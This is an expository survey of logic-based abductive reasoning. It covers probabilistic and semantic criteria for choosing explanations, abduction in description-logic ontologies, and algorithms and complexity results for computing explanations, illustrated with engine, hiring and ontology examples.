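The order of the rules can change which explanation is most probable. For example, the output of an and-gate is off if either input is off. Suppose each input is independently off half the time. If the rule for the first input comes first, the explanations are "first input off" (0.5) and "first input on, second off" (0.25). Reversing the order makes "second input off" the most probable explanation, at 0.5. The probabilities of the explanations add up to 0.75 in both cases. Poole regards this sensitivity as endemic to methods that look for the most likely diagnosis, and gives it as a reason to rely on the sum.

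Poole proved that these theories, despite requiring independence, can represent any Bayesian network whose variables have finitely many values. If two faults tend to occur together, the user adds a hypothesis for whatever links them, such as poor maintenance. This may make the number of hypotheses grow exponentially.

The same device handles causes that do not always produce their effects. In one of Poole's networks, a fire has probability 0.01 and produces smoke with probability 0.9. When there is no fire, smoke appears with probability 0.01. The explanation that a fire caused the smoke has probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The explanation that there is no fire and the smoke has another source has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so it is slightly more probable.

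### Complete assignments and partial explanations

The most probable assignment in a Bayesian network gives a value to every variable, including those irrelevant to the observation. If the third inverter is blown, the output is off whatever the other two are doing. Poole's explanation therefore leaves their states unspecified and has probability 0.0100. The most probable complete assignment with the third inverter blown has the other two working and has probability 0.0090. The blown third inverter then ties with the blown first one, although the third is more likely to be blown. With many irrelevant variables, a good explanation can be split into so many assignments that each looks improbable. Poole makes a similar complaint about the diagnostic method of Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, which also ranks complete assignments and so treats irrelevant differences like substantial ones.

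Choosing the explanation with the lowest total penalty is often good enough when faults are rare and roughly independent, the rules have few exceptions, and the user wants one explanation to start from. It works best when one explanation is far more probable than all the others together. In another of Poole's examples, a program that interprets a simple line drawing as a map of roads, rivers and shores finds four explanations, and the best has 92 per cent of the total probability. But an explanation can be twice as probable as any other and still probably be false if there are ten others, so the margin over the runner-up is not a reliable guide. A doctor who needs to know how likely a disease is before operating therefore has to add up the probabilities of the explanations that include it and compare the total with that of the explanations that do not.

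## The logically weakest explanation, and explanations in ontologies

Counting hypotheses does not measure how much each one assumes. The single atom `hep_mig` ("hepatitis and migraine") is a stronger assumption than `hepatitis`, yet subset-minimality and minimum size treat the two as equal.

### Comparing what explanations imply

Given a theory T, an explanation φ is weaker than an explanation ψ if T ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ but T ∪ {φ} ⊭ ψ, so φ assumes less than ψ. In *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC*, Del-Pinto and Schmidt (2018) look for an explanation that has no weaker alternative, a property called semantic minimality.

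The example has two rules, "a implies b" and "b implies c". Both a and b explain c, and each is a single assumption, so both are subset-minimal and have minimum size. But b is weaker, because a implies b but not the reverse. In the garage, the rules might be `leak → low_water` and `low_water → overheating`. A mechanic who assumes a leak must also accept low water, but low water could have another cause.

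*Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL* (Haifani, Koopmann and colleagues, 2022) defines semantic minimality the opposite way, so that the stronger of two explanations is preferred over the weaker.

Subset-minimality is needed even when weaker explanations are preferred. Suppose low water causes overheating, overheating turns on a warning light, and "the light is on" is also an allowed hypothesis. Given the theory, "the water is low and the light is on" is equivalent to "the water is low", so neither is weaker. Subset-minimality rules out the first because it includes the light unnecessarily.

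### The explanation that all the others imply

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be all the explanations that one can build from the list, and read each as the claim that all its members are true. If explanations may contain "or", the disjunction S₁ ∨ … ∨ Sₙ is also an explanation, and all the others imply it.

1. In any situation where T and the disjunction are true, at least one Sᵢ is true. T and Sᵢ together entail M, so M is true as well.
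2. Each Sᵢ is consistent with T, so the disjunction is too.
3. Each Sᵢ implies the disjunction.

The disjunction needs only the subset-minimal explanations, because every larger explanation implies a smaller one. For the engine with both symptoms, the disjunction is equivalent to `rich ∧ (low_oil ∨ low_water)`. This is the weakest explanation in the original theory, and it is the same sentence the mechanic deduced earlier as the strongest conclusion about the faults in the closed theory.

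The weakest explanation can be much shorter than a list of all the minimal explanations. If each of twenty symptoms has two possible causes of its own, and all the causes are compatible, there are 2²⁰ minimal explanations, or about a million. The weakest explanation has only twenty clauses joined by "and", one for each symptom, of the form "cause A or cause B".

Some alternatives add nothing to the disjunction. Suppose a missed service always leaves the oil or the water low. A missed service then explains overheating, but it already implies "low oil or low water", so adding it changes nothing. Adding a fault that the theory rules out also changes nothing. Del-Pinto and Schmidt, whose example has the same structure, require both kinds of alternative to be removed. Otherwise a user might treat the missed service as an independent explanation to investigate, or think the impossible fault is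 possible.

Which explanation is weakest depends on the permitted vocabulary. Permitting more terms can only add candidates, so the weakest explanation may become weaker but never stronger. If `leak` is the only permitted term, the weakest explanation is `leak`. If `low_water` is also permitted, it is `low_water`, and if `overheating` is permitted too, the observation becomes its own explanation. With no limits at all, the weakest explanation is the uninformative sentence T → M ("if the theory is true, then the observation is true"), because every explanation implies it. A preference for weak explanations therefore requires restricting the vocabulary first.

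### Safe explanations and informative ones

The argument for weak explanations is that they are less likely to be wrong. If ψ implies φ given the theory, φ is at least as probable as ψ. For the engine's two symptoms, the weakest explanation has probability 0.0059, the total that Poole's method gave earlier, while `{rich, low_oil}` has probability 0.005. If the theory lists every cause, the weakest explanation is true exactly when the symptoms occur, so a mechanic who has seen the symptoms can be certain of it.

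Such certainty is little help to someone who has to decide whether to add oil or water. A more specific explanation entails everything that a weaker one does, and usually more, which makes it both riskier and easier to test. For example, if the theory says that a leak makes a puddle, the mechanic can look under the car. A dry floor rules out a leak, but the water could still be low.

In *Explanatory relations in arbitrary logics based on satisfaction systems, cutting and retraction*, Aiguier, Atif and colleagues (2018) give a definition that favours more specific explanations and covers many logics. They start with the set of situations in which the theory and the observation are both true, and cut it down as far as they can while keeping it consistent. An explanation is preferred if all its situations lie inside one of the resulting sets. Which explanations are preferred depends on how the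 set is cut. Earlier work on propositional logic used erosion, an image-processing operation that strips the outer layer from a shape.

In the engine example, ten combinations of faults explain overheating. Erosion keeps a combination only if adding or removing any single fault gives another of the ten. The only one it keeps is low oil together with low water, with a mixture that is neither rich nor lean. Its merit is that the engine would still overheat if the mechanic were wrong about any one fault. But it is less probable than low oil alone, and it is not subset-minimal. Extra detail is worth having when it leads to a test or a repair, and here the second low fluid is no better a guide to either than the first.

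### Missing conclusions in an ontology

These choices matter for ontologies, which can be too large for anyone to foresee what follows from them. According to Haifani and colleagues, the medical ontology SNOMED CT contains over 350,000 statements. When an expected conclusion does not follow, an editor wants to know what the ontology lacks. This is an abductive problem in which the ontology is T and the expected conclusion is M.

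Description logics describe concepts (classes of things, such as researchers) and roles (relations between things, such as "writes"). General statements go in the TBox and facts about individuals go in the ABox. EL, one of the simplest of these logics, can express "and" and "is related to some", as in "everyone who writes some research paper is a researcher". It cannot express a contradiction, so every hypothesis is consistent with an EL ontology. ALC adds "or", "not" and "is related only to".

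Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, use a small example about hiring. Its TBox has these rules:

- The company hires anyone who is qualified and an AI expert.
- Anyone who publishes in an AI field is an AI expert.
- Anyone who works in an AI field is an AI expert.
- Anyone who publishes in a theoretical field is a theorist.

According to the ABox, Alice and Bob are both qualified. Alice publishes in machine learning, which is an AI field, and Bob publishes in mathematics, which is a theoretical field. It follows that the company hires Alice, but not that it hires Bob. Any one of these facts would supply the missing conclusion:

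| Added fact | What it implies, given the rest |
|---|---|
| The company hires Bob | nothing further about Bob |
| Bob is an AI expert | the company hires Bob |
| Bob publishes in machine learning | Bob is an AI expert, and the company hires him |
| Bob works in machine learning | Bob is an AI expert, and the company hires him |

Each explanation consists of one fact, so size and subset-minimality cannot distinguish between them. The trivial explanation in the top row is the weakest. The next weakest is that Bob is an AI expert. The two facts about machine learning are the most specific, and neither implies the other.

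One could try to exclude trivial answers with a test. Glimm, Kazakov and Welt (2022), in *Concept Abduction for Description Logics*, look for sets of concepts that together guarantee membership of the observed concept. They reject a set if it would do so even in an empty ontology, as "hired" would when offered as an explanation of "hired". They also reject a set if the ontology already contains the guarantee as a rule. "Qualified and an AI expert" fails this second condition because the first hiring rule is that anyone who is both is hired, so the test favours more specific answers.

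The test against stated rules depends on the wording of the ontology rather than its content, so Levesque's argument about propositions applies again. If an editor adds the redundant rule that the company hires qualified people who publish in an AI field, nothing new follows from the ontology, but the test now rejects that explanation too.

### Choosing the terms

The more common remedy is to let the user choose the terms. *Signature-Based Abduction with Fresh Individuals and Complex Concepts for Description Logics* (Koopmann, 2021) defines a problem by a knowledge base, a set of facts to explain and a signature, the set of concept and role names that may occur in a hypothesis. A hypothesis is a set of facts in those terms that passes the usual tests of consistency and entailment.

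In Koopmann's example, holes have appeared in a street near a canal because the ground is unstable. In the ontology, evaporite, a kind of rock, dissolves if it borders a waterway without a waterproof lining, and the ground above dissolving evaporite is unstable. The signature excludes "dissolution", because dissolution alone would be too shallow an explanation, and "waterway", because the geologists already know where the waterways are. The hypothesis is that an evaporite formation lies under the street and borders the canal, and that the canal has no waterproof lining. Geologists can check both claims. The formation has no name in the data, so the hypothesis must introduce a new individual, much as Poole allowed "hunting somewhere" to refer to an unnamed place.

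Del-Pinto and Schmidt compute the weakest explanation in the permitted terms by forgetting the others. Forgetting a term produces an ontology without it that still entails everything the original entailed in the remaining vocabulary. The method relies on the fact that T and H together entail M exactly when T and ¬M together entail ¬H. The strongest consequence of denying the observation is therefore the denial of the weakest explanation. If Bob's case must do without the terms "hired" and "AI expert", the steps are:

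1. Suppose that the company does not hire Bob. Then he is not both qualified and an AI expert.
2. Use the other rules to eliminate "AI expert". Either Bob is not qualified or he does not publish in an AI field. Also, either he is not qualified or he does not work in one.
3. Discard every sentence that already follows from the ontology and the remaining sentences. Both sentences about Bob survive.
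4. Negate what is left. Bob is qualified and publishes in an AI field, or he is qualified and works in one.

The answer includes the fact that Bob is qualified, which is already in the ABox. Del-Pinto and Schmidt remove superfluous alternatives, but leave it to a further preference criterion to remove superfluous parts within an alternative. Their method also cannot forget roles, and neither the observation nor the explanation can contain an assertion that a role relates two named individuals, so it can return "Bob publishes in an AI field" but not "Bob publishes in machine learning".

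The user must forget at least one concept that occurs in the observation, or the method returns the observation itself. Forgetting more terms makes the explanation more specific. If the user forgets only "hired", the explanation is in effect that Bob is an AI expert. If the user also forgets "AI expert", it becomes that Bob publishes or works in an AI field. Del-Pinto and Schmidt suggest starting with a general explanation and refining it in this way. This seems better than always preferring weak explanations or always preferring specific ones, because the user can stop when the explanation is specific enough to act on.

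Discarding redundant sentences is essential in a large ontology. Del-Pinto and Schmidt tested the method on nine ontologies, with thirty random observations for each. In a disease ontology of about 7,900 statements, it discarded 7,891 sentences on average and returned an explanation with about seven alternatives. Some explanations were far longer, including one with 457 alternatives in an ontology of about 15,000 statements. Few users would read all of an explanation that long, even though it was the weakest in the permitted terms.

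### How large an explanation can become

An explanation that covers every possibility can be extremely long. Koopmann asked whether accepting any hypothesis, instead of requiring one that all the others imply, would keep explanations short. In general, it does not. The table gives the worst-case size of the smallest hypothesis, relative to the size of the problem. A simple fact says that an individual belongs to a named concept, or that a role relates two individuals. A complex fact can use a description such as "borders only unlined canals".

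| Description logic | What the hypothesis may contain | Size of the smallest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| EL | simple facts | polynomial |
| EL with contradictions | simple facts and new individuals | exponential |
| EL with contradictions | complex facts, no new individuals | double exponential |
| ALC | complex facts and new individuals | triple exponential |
| ALC with "at most one" | simple facts and new individuals | no general bound |

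Abduction in EL is easy because nothing in EL can cause a contradiction. One can therefore assume every permitted fact about the named individuals at once, and if these facts together do not entail the observation, no subset of them will.

The exponential case uses a binary counter with n digits. Under the ontology's rules, an object with a certain mark has the value zero, an object linked to one with value k has the value k + 1, and an object whose digits are all 1 belongs to the observed concept. To explain why a given object belongs to this concept, the hypothesis must contain a chain of objects from that object down to one with value zero. A loop would be shorter, but it would give one object two values, which contradicts the ontology. With twenty digits, a small ontology requires a chain of 1,048,576 objects.

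An ontology of diseases or streets would not normally look like this, so we can infer little about typical cases from these results. But they show that a short explanation does not always exist. Glimm and colleagues also note that there can be exponentially many explanations, even counting only the minimal ones.

### Hypotheses that stay connected to the question

A restricted vocabulary still leaves room for arbitrary answers. Haifani and colleagues describe an ontology in which a professor is a doctor employed at a university chair, and every doctor has a PhD. Anyone employed in a research position who has a diploma is a researcher, and so is anyone who writes a research paper. Finally, everyone who provides funds writes grant applications. The ontology should entail that every professor is a researcher, but it does not. Two pairs of general statements would each repair it:

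- Every chair is a research position, and every PhD is a diploma.
- Every professor provides funds, and every grant application is a research paper.

Both pairs are subset-minimal and the same size, and neither implies the other. But providing funds has nothing to do with the question. Any other statement that things of one kind write things of another kind could replace the one about grant applications.

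Haifani and colleagues propose a criterion called connection-minimality, which rejects the pair about funds. It requires two descriptions. One, D₁, must already follow from being a professor, and the other, D₂, must already be enough to make someone a researcher. D₂ must also have no superfluous part. The hypothesis may then contain only the statements needed to get from the parts of D₁ to the corresponding parts of D₂:

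| | D₁: what a professor has | D₂: what makes a researcher | Missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | a chair | a research position | every chair is a research position |
| Qualification | a PhD | a diploma | every PhD is a diploma |

The pair about funds fails because it needs two separate links, one from professors to people who provide funds and another from grant applications to research papers. The ontology doesn't connect professors to grant applications until the first link is added.

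Another of their examples illustrates the same point. The ontology says that lions are felids, mammals are animals and houses are buildings, and the missing conclusion is that lions are animals. Adding "felids are houses" and "buildings are mammals" would make this follow, but only through an absurd detour. The criterion is not strictly needed here, because the detour, given the ontology, implies the sensible explanation that felids are mammals, so preferring the weaker explanation also rejects the detour. The professor example is the stronger argument for a new criterion.

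Connection-minimality does not exclude every hypothesis that just restates the missing conclusion. If all terms are permitted, one connection-minimal hypothesis is that everyone who is both a professor and a doctor is a researcher. Since all professors are doctors, this is equivalent to the missing conclusion that all professors are researchers. To rule it out, the user still has to leave "researcher" out of the permitted vocabulary.

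Both methods are available in Evee, a set of plug-ins for the ontology editor Protégé. *Why Not? Explaining Missing Entailments with Evee* describes how the signature-based service splits the weakest explanation into its alternatives and lists them as separate hypotheses. The list can be infinite. In an example about Ebola, a patient may have caught the disease from someone who had contact with an infected bat, from someone infected by such a person, and so on. The service shows the shallowest hypotheses first and produces more on request. The connection-minimal service puts a hypothesis later in the list if another one implies it, so the more specific hypotheses come first.

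Evee can also show a counterexample, a situation in which the ontology is true and the expected conclusion is false. In an incomplete ontology of pizzas, one counterexample contained a topping that was both mozzarella and tomato. This revealed a second omission, since nobody had stated that no cheese is a vegetable. A hypothesis that only made the expected conclusion follow would have left this omission in place. When the paper appeared in 2023, the plug-ins had not yet been tested with users, so it gives no evidence about which order or kind of explanation people find most helpful.

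### Why Alice and not Bob

Bob may care more about why the company chose Alice over him than about all the ways to get hired. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) defines contrastive explanations for such questions. In its version of the example, the company interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. A person is qualified if they lead a group or have funding. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published only at a conference.

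Separate answers about the two candidates can be hard to compare. One answer might explain Alice's interview by her journal paper and her group, while the other says that Bob would have been interviewed if his conference were a journal and he had funding. A contrastive explanation applies the same three conditions to both: the person published somewhere, that place is a journal, and the person has funding. Alice meets all three. Bob meets only the first, which is therefore the commonality, and the other two are the difference.

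Including facts that the ontology implies but does not state can make the difference smaller. In another example from the 2025 paper, professors are qualified, and qualified nominees receive a job offer. Alice is a professor and a nominee, and the ABox records Bob as qualified. Comparing only the recorded facts gives two differences: Bob is not a professor, and he is not a nominee. With Alice's implied qualification included, the only difference is the nomination, which shows that Bob did not need to be a professor.

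A contrastive explanation may assume facts that contradict the ontology's facts about Bob. Suppose leading a group is the only way to be qualified, postdocs cannot lead groups, and Bob is a postdoc. The explanation is then that he would have needed to lead a group, with "Bob is a postdoc" listed as a conflict. Formally, the conflict set is a minimal set of recorded facts whose removal makes the assumed facts consistent with the rest.

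Koopmann and colleagues show that minimizing conflicts can make explanations much larger. One of their abstract examples can be illustrated with a club that invites anyone who knows someone who knows a member. Alice is a member and is recorded as knowing herself. Bob is not a member and knows no members, so supposing that he is a member like Alice would cause a contradiction. To avoid this conflict, the explanation has to include another person, outside the club, whom Bob knows and who knows Alice.

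A conflict-minimal explanation can be exponentially large, and the proof uses Koopmann's earlier results on chains of new individuals. Checking that an explanation is conflict-minimal can take exponential time, even in EL with contradictions. In the same logic, finding an explanation whose difference has no removable part takes only polynomial time. Banning new individuals keeps explanations small, but even then no polynomial-time method can check conflict-minimality unless P equals NP.

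Mahmood and colleagues return to Bob's missed job with a simpler procedure. They take the facts that led the company to hire Alice, replace her name with Bob's, and see which of the resulting facts are missing. Bob is qualified, so the only missing fact is that he publishes in machine learning. Working in machine learning would also have been enough, but it involves a rule that played no part in Alice's case. Their measure, divergence, counts the statements that differ between the two cases after the change of names. It is 0 for publishing and 4 for working, so it can decide between the two explanations where size and weakness could not.

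The measure can also favour a more specific explanation over a weaker one of the same size. Suppose Alice has two properties that together give her a third, which leads to the conclusion. One explanation is that Bob lacks the third property, and another is that he lacks the original two. Mahmood and colleagues prefer the latter because it describes Bob in the terms that applied to Alice.

If the hiring ontology also contains the axiom that theorists cannot be AI experts, the only consistent explanation is the trivial one that the company hires Bob. Mahmood and colleagues keep the explanation about publishing in machine learning and report that it conflicts with the ABox assertions about Bob's work in mathematics. They rank explanations without regard to conflicts and leave minimising conflicts to future work.

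Conflicts were rare in the tests of both methods. Koopmann and colleagues found none in 14 knowledge bases in EL with contradictions, and an average of 0.36 conflicting facts per explanation in 67 knowledge bases in a more expressive logic. Mahmood and colleagues found conflicts in 4 per cent of cases across 41 knowledge bases. But programs generated the questions in both studies, and many of the knowledge bases recorded only simple facts about individuals. People tend to ask why something is missing when they had a reason to expect it, and they may need to see the recorded fact that blocks it.

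## Computing explanations and what each criterion costs

With forty hypotheses there are about a trillion candidates, so a program has to find explanations without testing every one. The engine theory with both symptoms is large enough to illustrate three standard methods for doing this.

### Prime implicates and the ATMS

An implicate of a theory is a clause that the theory entails. It is prime if dropping any of its literals leaves a clause that the theory does not entail. To use prime implicates on the engine, we first turn the two symptoms into one by adding the rule `high_fuel ∧ overheating → both`. The program then combines rules by resolution, which here means replacing a condition of one rule with the conditions of another rule that leads to it:

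1. The rule `rich → high_fuel` turns the new rule into `rich ∧ overheating → both`.
2. The three rules about overheating turn this into `rich ∧ lean → both`, `rich ∧ low_oil → both` and `rich ∧ low_water → both`.
3. As a clause, `rich ∧ lean → both` is `¬rich ∨ ¬lean ∨ both`. It is not prime, because the theory already contains the shorter clause `¬rich ∨ ¬lean`.

The two remaining prime implicates have only listed hypotheses as conditions, and these two sets of conditions are the subset-minimal explanations `{rich, low_oil}` and `{rich, low_water}`.

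Eiter and Makino, in *On Computing all Abductive Explanations*, state the general result that a set E of hypotheses, other than {q}, is a subset-minimal explanation of an atom q exactly when the clause "if everything in E, then q" is a prime implicate of the theory. If E had a superfluous member, the theory would also entail the clause without that member. If E contradicted the theory, the theory would entail the denial of E, which is the same clause without q. In either case the original clause would not be prime, so if it is prime, E is both minimal and consistent with the theory.

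An assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), a kind of program that Johan de Kleer introduced in 1986, keeps these results for every atom. Each atom has a label, which lists the minimal consistent sets of hypotheses that entail it:

| Atom | Label |
|---|---|
| `high_fuel` | `{rich}` |
| `overheating` | `{lean}`, `{low_oil}`, `{low_water}` |
| `both` | `{rich, low_oil}`, `{rich, low_water}` |

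The program fills in the last row by joining each set in the first row with each set in the second. This gives three sets, and the program discards `{rich, lean}` because it is on a separate list of forbidden combinations, called nogoods. If the mechanic later finds that the oil is full, `{low_oil}` becomes a nogood and the program deletes every set that contains it, without searching again.

An ATMS is therefore useful for answering many questions from one theory, as when a technician takes one measurement after another. Its weakness is that its labels can be very long. In the earlier example of twenty symptoms with two possible causes each, it would have to build a label of about a million sets, even if the technician wanted only one explanation.

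### Deleting hypotheses one at a time

A program can find a single subset-minimal explanation by starting with a large one and shrinking it. Zanuttini (2003), in *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction*, starts from a full hypothesis, which specifies whether each fault on the list is present or absent. Twelve of the sixteen combinations of engine faults are consistent with the theory. In nine of these, at least one symptom could still be missing. The other three guarantee both symptoms, so the program can start from any of them.

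Suppose the program picks a rich mixture that is not lean, with low oil and low water. It then makes the single pass of deletions described in the section on minimal explanations, a procedure that Zanuttini credits to Bart Selman and Hector Levesque:

1. Without `low_oil`, the rest still entails both symptoms, so `low_oil` goes.
2. Without `rich`, nothing accounts for the fuel consumption, so `rich` stays.
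3. Without `¬lean`, the rest still entails both symptoms, so `¬lean` goes.
4. Without `low_water`, nothing now accounts for the overheating, so `low_water` stays.

The result is `{rich, low_water}`. Trying `low_water` before `low_oil` would have given `{rich, low_oil}` instead.

The shrinking takes four entailment tests, and would take forty for a list of forty hypotheses. Finding the starting point is usually harder. Zanuttini does it by describing the situations in which the theory is true and the observation false, and then forgetting (in the sense of the previous section) every atom that is not a hypothesis. The result describes the combinations of faults that do not guarantee the symptoms, so the program can start from any other combination that the theory allows. Forgetting is fast for some kinds of theory, such as systems of linear equations over 0 and 1, where Gaussian elimination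 does it.

### Hitting sets for the lowest penalty

Deleting hypotheses one at a time gives no control over which minimal explanation is found. To find the one with the lowest total penalty, recent programs work upward from low-penalty candidates. They use SAT solvers, which take a set of clauses and either find a situation in which all are true or report that there is none. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016) describe the basic method and then improve it in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*.

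Each round begins with the candidate that has the lowest total penalty among those not yet excluded. The solver looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the theory and the candidate are true but a symptom is missing. If it finds one, every explanation must contain at least one of the hypotheses that are false in that situation, because a candidate without any of them would also be true there and so would not entail the symptoms. The program records these hypotheses as a set, and the next candidate must be a hitting set, which includes at least one member of every set recorded so far.

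With the penalties used earlier to represent levels (3 each for `rich` and `low_oil`, 1 each for `lean` and `low_water`), a run could go like this:

| Candidate | Total | Outcome of the test | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{}` | 0 | Counterexample: no faults and no symptoms | At least one of the four faults |
| `{lean}` | 1 | Counterexample: lean, low oil and low water, with normal fuel consumption | `rich` |
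| `{rich}` | 3 | Counterexample: rich only, with no overheating | `lean`, `low_oil` or `low_water` |
| `{rich, lean}` | 4 | No counterexample, but inconsistent with the theory | `low_oil` or `low_water` |
| `{rich, low_water}` | 4 | No counterexample, and consistent | None: this is the answer |

The fourth row needs a second call to the solver to check consistency, because an inconsistent candidate has no counterexamples either. The requirement this row adds is safe because every explanation contains a hypothesis outside `{rich, lean}`. An explanation without one would have to be a proper subset of the pair, with a lower total, and would meet all the earlier requirements, so the program would have proposed it instead of the pair.

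The last candidate must have the lowest total penalty of all explanations, because every explanation meets the recorded requirements and no set that meets them has a lower one.

Some counterexamples exclude more candidates than others. The situation with no faults excluded only the empty set, while the one in the second row showed at once that the mixture must be rich. Ignatiev and colleagues look for counterexamples in which few hypotheses are false, and consider only candidates that are consistent with the theory. They show that their program, Hyper, can need exponentially fewer solver calls than the earlier version. The number of rounds is still exponential in the worst case.

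### Classes of difficult questions

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. A question counts as easy, or polynomial, if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Harder classes are easiest to describe by what someone would need in order to check an answer:

| Class | Which questions belong to it |
|---|---|
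| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. |
| co-NP | Every "no" has such a proof. |
| Σ₂ᴾ | Every "yes" has such a proof, if the checker gets NP questions answered for free. |
| Π₂ᴾ | Every "no" has such a proof, if the checker gets NP questions answered for free. |
| Σ₃ᴾ and Π₃ᴾ | The same as Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ, but with free answers to Σ₂ᴾ questions. |
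| Δ₂ᴾ and Δ₃ᴾ | A program can find the answer in polynomial time with free answers to NP questions (Δ₂ᴾ) or Σ₂ᴾ questions (Δ₃ᴾ). |

Checking whether a set of clauses is consistent is an NP problem, because a situation in which all the clauses are true proves consistency. Entailment is a co-NP problem, because a counterexample proves that a theory does not entail an observation. NP and co-NP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the classes with subscripts 2 and 3 form the second and third levels. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so it is one of the hardest in the class. Researchers generally assume that the levels differ, but nobody has proved it.

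Checking a candidate explanation requires deciding whether it is consistent with the theory, which is an NP question, and whether it entails the observation, which is a co-NP question. Problems that combine an NP question and a co-NP question in this way form the class Dᴾ, and Thomas and Vollmer (2010) list candidate checking as Dᴾ-complete in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*.

### Two sources of difficulty

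Eiter and Gottlob (1995), in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction*, proved that deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Membership in Σ₂ᴾ is simple to show, because a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guess an explanation and check it with a consistency oracle. The oracle can also check entailment, since a theory and a candidate explanation entail the observation exactly when they are inconsistent with its negation.

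To show that no problem in the class is harder, one translates a known Σ₂ᴾ-complete question into an abductive problem. Let φ be a formula whose atoms fall into two groups, X and Y. Is there a way to set the atoms in X so that φ is true however one then sets the atoms in Y? The translation goes as follows:

1. For each atom x in X, add a new atom x′ and the sentence `x′ ↔ ¬x`. The hypotheses are all the atoms x and x′.
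2. Add a new atom s and the sentence `φ → s`. The observation is s.
3. If a suitable setting of X exists, the hypotheses that describe it make φ true in every situation, so they entail s.
4. Conversely, suppose S is an explanation. It is consistent, so it agrees with some setting of X. If φ were false for some choice of Y under this setting, s could be false as well, and S would not entail s. So the setting is suitable.

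For example, let φ be `x ∨ y`, with x in X and y in Y. Then `{x}` explains s, because once x is true, φ is true whatever y is. If φ is `x ↔ y` instead, s has no explanation, because whether x is true or false, some value of y makes φ false.

Abduction is hard because there are exponentially many candidate explanations and because testing one means considering every situation. These difficulties correspond to the two steps of the original question, choosing X and then allowing for every Y. Restricting the problem can remove either difficulty.

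If the theory is Horn, a program can test consistency and the entailment of an atom in polynomial time by applying the rules until nothing new follows. It must still search among the candidate explanations, so the complexity of deciding whether an explanation exists drops from Σ₂ᴾ only to NP.

No search through candidates is needed if the full list of hypotheses H is consistent with the theory T, because every subset of H is then consistent with T too. If any candidate, together with T, entails the observation M, so does H, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. H is then itself an explanation, so an explanation exists exactly when T ∪ H ⊨ M. Checking this takes one entailment test, which makes existence a co-NP question. Deleting unneeded hypotheses one at a time then reduces H to a subset-minimal explanation. The classifier decisions discussed earlier are an example.

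The complexity of existence for the four combinations is:

| | Some hypotheses exclude others | All hypotheses are jointly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | Σ₂ᴾ | co-NP |
| Horn theory | NP | P |

A definite Horn theory always belongs in the bottom right, because it contains no prohibitions. The same four classes appear in Gustav Nordh and Bruno Zanuttini's 2008 classification of restricted kinds of theory, which *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) describes. Thomas and Vollmer report a classification with only three classes, Σ₂ᴾ, NP and P, which allows an explanation to contain the negation of any atom on the list. The list then in effect contains both `x` and `¬x`, so its members are never jointly consistent and the shortcut through the full list is not available.

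### What each criterion adds

A hypothesis is relevant if it occurs in at least one acceptable explanation and necessary if it occurs in all of them. In the engine problem with subset-minimal explanations, `rich` is necessary, `low_oil` and `low_water` are relevant but not necessary, and `lean` is not relevant. Eiter and Gottlob determined the complexity of both questions for each criterion. Every entry other than P means that the problem is complete for the class, and "few questions" means that the number of free answers grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size:

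| Question | General theory | Horn | Definite Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an explanation exist? | Σ₂ᴾ | NP | P |
| Relevant, any explanation acceptable | Σ₂ᴾ | NP | P |
| Necessary, any explanation acceptable | Π₂ᴾ | co-NP | P |
| Relevant, subset-minimal | Σ₂ᴾ | NP | NP |
| Necessary, subset-minimal | Π₂ᴾ | co-NP | P |
| Relevant or necessary, minimum size | Δ₃ᴾ, few questions | Δ₂ᴾ, few questions | Δ₂ᴾ, few questions |
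| Relevant or necessary, lowest penalty | Δ₃ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ |
| Relevant, priority levels with subsets | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | NP |
| Necessary, priority levels with subsets | Π₃ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ | co-NP |

Existence needs only one row because a problem that has any explanation also has a best one under each criterion.

In a general theory, requiring explanations to be subset-minimal does not raise the complexity of deciding relevance or necessity. To show that a hypothesis is relevant, one presents an explanation that contains it, and the checker confirms minimality by removing one member at a time, which takes at most one extra oracle call per hypothesis. The necessary hypotheses stay the same, because every explanation contains a subset-minimal one, so a hypothesis that occurs in all the minimal explanations occurs in every explanation. To test whether a hypothesis is necessary, one deletes it from the list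 and checks whether an explanation still exists.

Definite Horn theories are the exception. If any explanation is acceptable, relevance is trivial, because the full list of hypotheses is an explanation whenever one exists. But a subset-minimal explanation that contains a given hypothesis can be hard to find. With the earlier rules `a → m` and `b ∧ c → m`, a program has to delete `a` from the list before it can show that `b` is relevant, because `a` makes `b` superfluous. In a large theory, the program has to search for the right hypotheses to delete first. Thomas and Vollmer report that Gerhard Friedrich, Gottlob and Wolfgang Nejdl proved in 1990 that finding such a subset-minimal explanation is NP-complete.

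Minimum size takes a little more computation, because the program must first find the smallest size. It can do this by repeated halving, checking whether there is an explanation with at most twenty hypotheses and, if so, whether there is one with at most ten. For forty hypotheses, six such questions are enough. The program then uses a seventh to check whether some explanation of that size contains the hypothesis in question. Penalties need more questions because there are more possible totals. If each of the forty penalties is a whole number of up to twenty binary digits, finding the lowest total can take 26 questions.

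Combining priority levels with subset comparison raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the earlier example with `a` on level 1, `{b, c}` is preferred to `{a}` although no part of `{a}` is superfluous, so checking that no member can be removed no longer shows that an explanation is best. The test must rule out every rival explanation built from lower-level hypotheses, and in a general theory this is as hard as deciding that no explanation exists.

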